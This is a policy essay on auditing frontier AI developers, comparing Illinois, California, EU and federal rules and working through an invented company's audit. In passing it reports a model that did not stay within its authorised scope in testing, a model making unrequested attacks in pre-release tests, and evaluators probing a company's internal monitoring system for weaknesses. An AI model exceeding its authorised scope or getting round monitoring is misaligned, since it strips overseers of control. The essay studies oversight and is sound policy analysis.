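The best-known stopped release followed a company's own tests. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal testing. By mid-November, OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* linked to a guide for using the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests kept one version from the public but delayed the series by only a month or two. Amodei has listed the delay of Mythos, an earlier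 Anthropic model, among the company's costly safety decisions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced several of them.

There is no publicly known comparable case of an outside evaluator's verdict stopping a major release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though AISI's pre-release tests had found unrequested attacks. AISI had switched off filters for those tests, and OpenAI may have judged the filters sufficient.

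Timing explains part of the difference. METR's November review of Anthropic's early-warning threshold covered the models as of 15 July, so the public learned of METR's doubts almost four months after that date. A company's own testers can examine a model throughout training and report to the people who set the release date. The strongest practical argument for embedded evaluators is that they could in principle do the same.

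But known cases probably understate what outsiders achieve. If an evaluator finds a fault and the company spends two weeks fixing it, the public may never hear that the release was late. In 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Their findings could have made the company safer without affecting any release. A company could make such effects visible by telling its evaluators the planned release date in advance and letting them publish it later, along with the date they reported each serious fault.

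## What laws and official agreements require of AI auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No other American state had such a law in July 2026, when the law firm DLA Piper published its briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California and the European Union also have rules for people who check AI systems, and six technology companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under nearly all of these rules, the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

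### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations and, counting their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

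The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, public reports on new models and honest statements about risk. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the models.

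Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

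### California

California's two laws, both enacted on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls on an AI system comply with state law. They cannot audit their own work or take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

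An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on the audit. An auditor can therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. Such a job is the kind of reward described in De Chiara and Schwarz's model of later employment.

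The second law, SB 813, requires a state agency to start designating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, by 1 January 2028. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an early version, courts hearing lawsuits over injuries or property damage would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a designated body had certified its system, unless the other side showed otherwise. The legislature dropped this provision, which would have given developers a reason to seek certification but also made a false pass more valuable.

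### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on sale. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, and the Act lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. For most of the listed uses, the developer does the assessment itself. A notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work, is needed mainly for biometric systems that do not fully follow the EU's harmonised standards. Many medical devices that contain AI also go to notified bodies, under the EU's medical device law. The high-risk rules, postponed in 2026, apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

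The developer usually picks and pays the notified body, as PIP did for its breast implants. But for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment. The notified body can examine the training and test data, run its own tests and, if other methods are not enough, get access to the model. The developer cannot sell the system without a certificate from the notified body, which can later suspend or withdraw it.

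The large models behind chatbots come under separate rules, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they meet them. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but developers may find it easier to qualify for if they offer evaluators unattractive terms.

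### The federal government

The Associated Press reported that the White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could break its promise and dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, though developers would still hire their own auditors. Judging by NPR's report from autumn 2026, neither this draft nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, had taken effect by then.

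### The safeguards compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | EU notified bodies | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Auditors of compliance with state AI law, from 2029 | Developers of some high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers that sign, since 2025 |
| Who appoints and pays | Developer | Client | Developer, except for police and border biometrics | Developer |
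| Limits on ties | No financial interest; fee cannot depend on the result | No relationship likely to impair independence; 12-month gap for the client's former staff who worked on the subject | No part in designing the system; no economic interest in the developer | Evaluator must be independent |
| What the auditor may see | All reasonably necessary materials | No set right; report must list gaps in access | Documents and data; the model if necessary | Adequate access to the model and information |
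| Who rechecks the work | Nobody routinely | State may investigate complaints | National authorities monitor the bodies | The EU's AI Office may test models itself |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Auditor's registration details; report goes to the client | Basic details of many certificates | Summary, where needed |
| Does a failure stop anything? | No | No | Yes | Not by itself |

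The greatest difference is what happens after a failure. A notified body can keep a system off the market, so its verdict is an acceptance decision. In Illinois the developer can keep selling a model after a bad audit, although the attorney general may sue it for breaking its own framework. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

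Who sets the standard matters almost as much. EU law sets requirements for high-risk systems, whereas in Illinois the developer writes the framework it is audited against. The Illinois act lists ten subjects for the framework to cover, from security to internal use, but sets no pass mark for any of them. A cautious developer that makes demanding promises could therefore fail its audit while a careless one with vague promises passes.

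The rules on ties between auditors and developers also differ, which could decide who gets the work. California's broad test might well rule out an auditor with a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic. Illinois prohibits only a "financial interest in the other party", which the act does not define. The phrase would clearly cover shares, but lawyers could argue about whether it covers a joint business. California's stricter test may not help in Illinois, because California's register covers audits of compliance with "state law", which probably means California law.

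None of the four arrangements requires anyone to repeat a random share of the auditor's work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### One developer's audit in Illinois

Suppose that by 2028 Northgate, the invented chatbot company, earns $800 million a year and has trained a model large enough to fall under the act. In its framework, Northgate promises to send each new chatbot 50 dangerous requests about viruses before release, and to withhold the chatbot if it answers any of them.

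In January Northgate interviews three audit firms. It hires the one that has never given a client a bad report and pays it a flat fee. This is legal if neither company has a financial interest in the other. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", but nobody approves it in advance. Northgate can't pay a bonus for passing, because fees may not depend on the result, but it can still offer the firm next year's contract.

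If Northgate has gamed the metric by training the chatbot on the 50 requests, an auditor who reads only the test results will miss it, but one who searches the training data may find the requests there. Northgate has still done what it promised, because its framework did not require the requests to be new. The auditor can criticise this weakness in its review of internal controls. If Northgate has told the public that the test proves the chatbot safe, the auditor may also have found a violation, because the act bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but that would be hard to argue when Northgate's engineers had trained the chatbot on the test.

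Suppose instead that the chatbot answered four of the requests and Northgate released it anyway, which clearly breaks the framework. An auditor who wants the 2029 contract could call the four answers immaterial, because the report only has to describe "material deviations" and say whether the developer "substantially complied". The report must also explain the auditor's method, list conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature, so a lenient auditor takes some personal risk. But Northgate can redact the test results on grounds of public safety, and the state gets the same redacted version as everyone else.

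The person most likely to expose the deal is one of Northgate's own safety staff, because the act bars the company from punishing them for reporting a violation to the state. Northgate must also keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model on the market and for five years afterward, so investigators might find the evidence later. However, the act penalizes only developers, so the auditor could be punished only under other laws.

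If the auditor were honest, the public would learn of the violation within 30 days of Northgate receiving the report. But the act sets no deadline for finishing the report, and people may have been using the chatbot for months by then. If skipping the safety work saved Northgate $4 million, as before, and the only penalty were the $1 million fine, cheating would be profitable even if Northgate were certain to be caught. Lost customers could easily cost Northgate more than the fine, so the published summary may deter it more than enforcement by the attorney general.

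### The case for light requirements

Supporters of light rules can point out that there are hardly any auditors to regulate. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. If only two or three firms can do the work, strict rules on their ties to developers could leave some developers without a qualified auditor. However, the act covers only very large companies, and their demand may persuade new firms to enter the market. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that lawmakers moved the start from 2027 to 2028, which gives the market more time, and clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

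A related objection is that nobody has agreed how to audit an AI developer. Laura Bennett, who testified against AB 1405 for the California Chamber of Commerce, called the bill "premature" because the field lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those come from other fields and give little guidance on questions such as how hard to try to jailbreak a model. An auditor might therefore meet every formal requirement with a weak test. Rob Ellerveld, who leads an organisation that supported the bill, replied that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors. California's timetable makes some sense on either view, because under SB 813 working groups will discuss standards before registration becomes compulsory. Illinois developers, however, will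 need auditors a year before California's register opens.

Trade secrets are a good reason to control copies of the full report, but a weaker reason to withhold it from the state, because the act already exempts full audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. Officials could read the report without making it public. It could still leak, and a small state agency may be easier to break into than an AI company.

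Delay is a stronger objection to the EU's system than to the American ones, because Illinois lets developers release a model without waiting for the audit. Duplication is a more realistic worry in the United States. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. Illinois has partly addressed this by letting developers follow a designated federal standard instead, if that standard is at least roughly as strict and also requires independent audits.

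### The case for public appointment or payment

A state could keep most of the Illinois act and still stop developers from choosing and directly paying their auditors. The act already requires the emergency management agency to charge each large developer its share of the cost of running the law. The legislature could add audit fees to that charge and let the agency choose the auditors, as Gujarat's experiment did with a central pool. If each audit cost $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately thorough one, repeating a fifth of the work would add about $200,000 per developer, or 0.04 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered.

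The harder problem is finding officials who can judge auditors. Even a register of auditors costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of that bill, which let clients choose their auditors. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed could also pressure its auditors, as the Soviet army pressured its inspectors when it needed tanks.

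New York State Senate bill S. 10373 suggests a compromise. It expressly lets developers choose their own verifier until 1 January 2029, which leaves room for a stricter arrangement after that. Developers would get their first audits from the few firms that exist now, while the state would have time to build up a list of others. By 2029, however, those first firms might lobby against the change to keep their clients, as existing auditors may have done in Gujarat.
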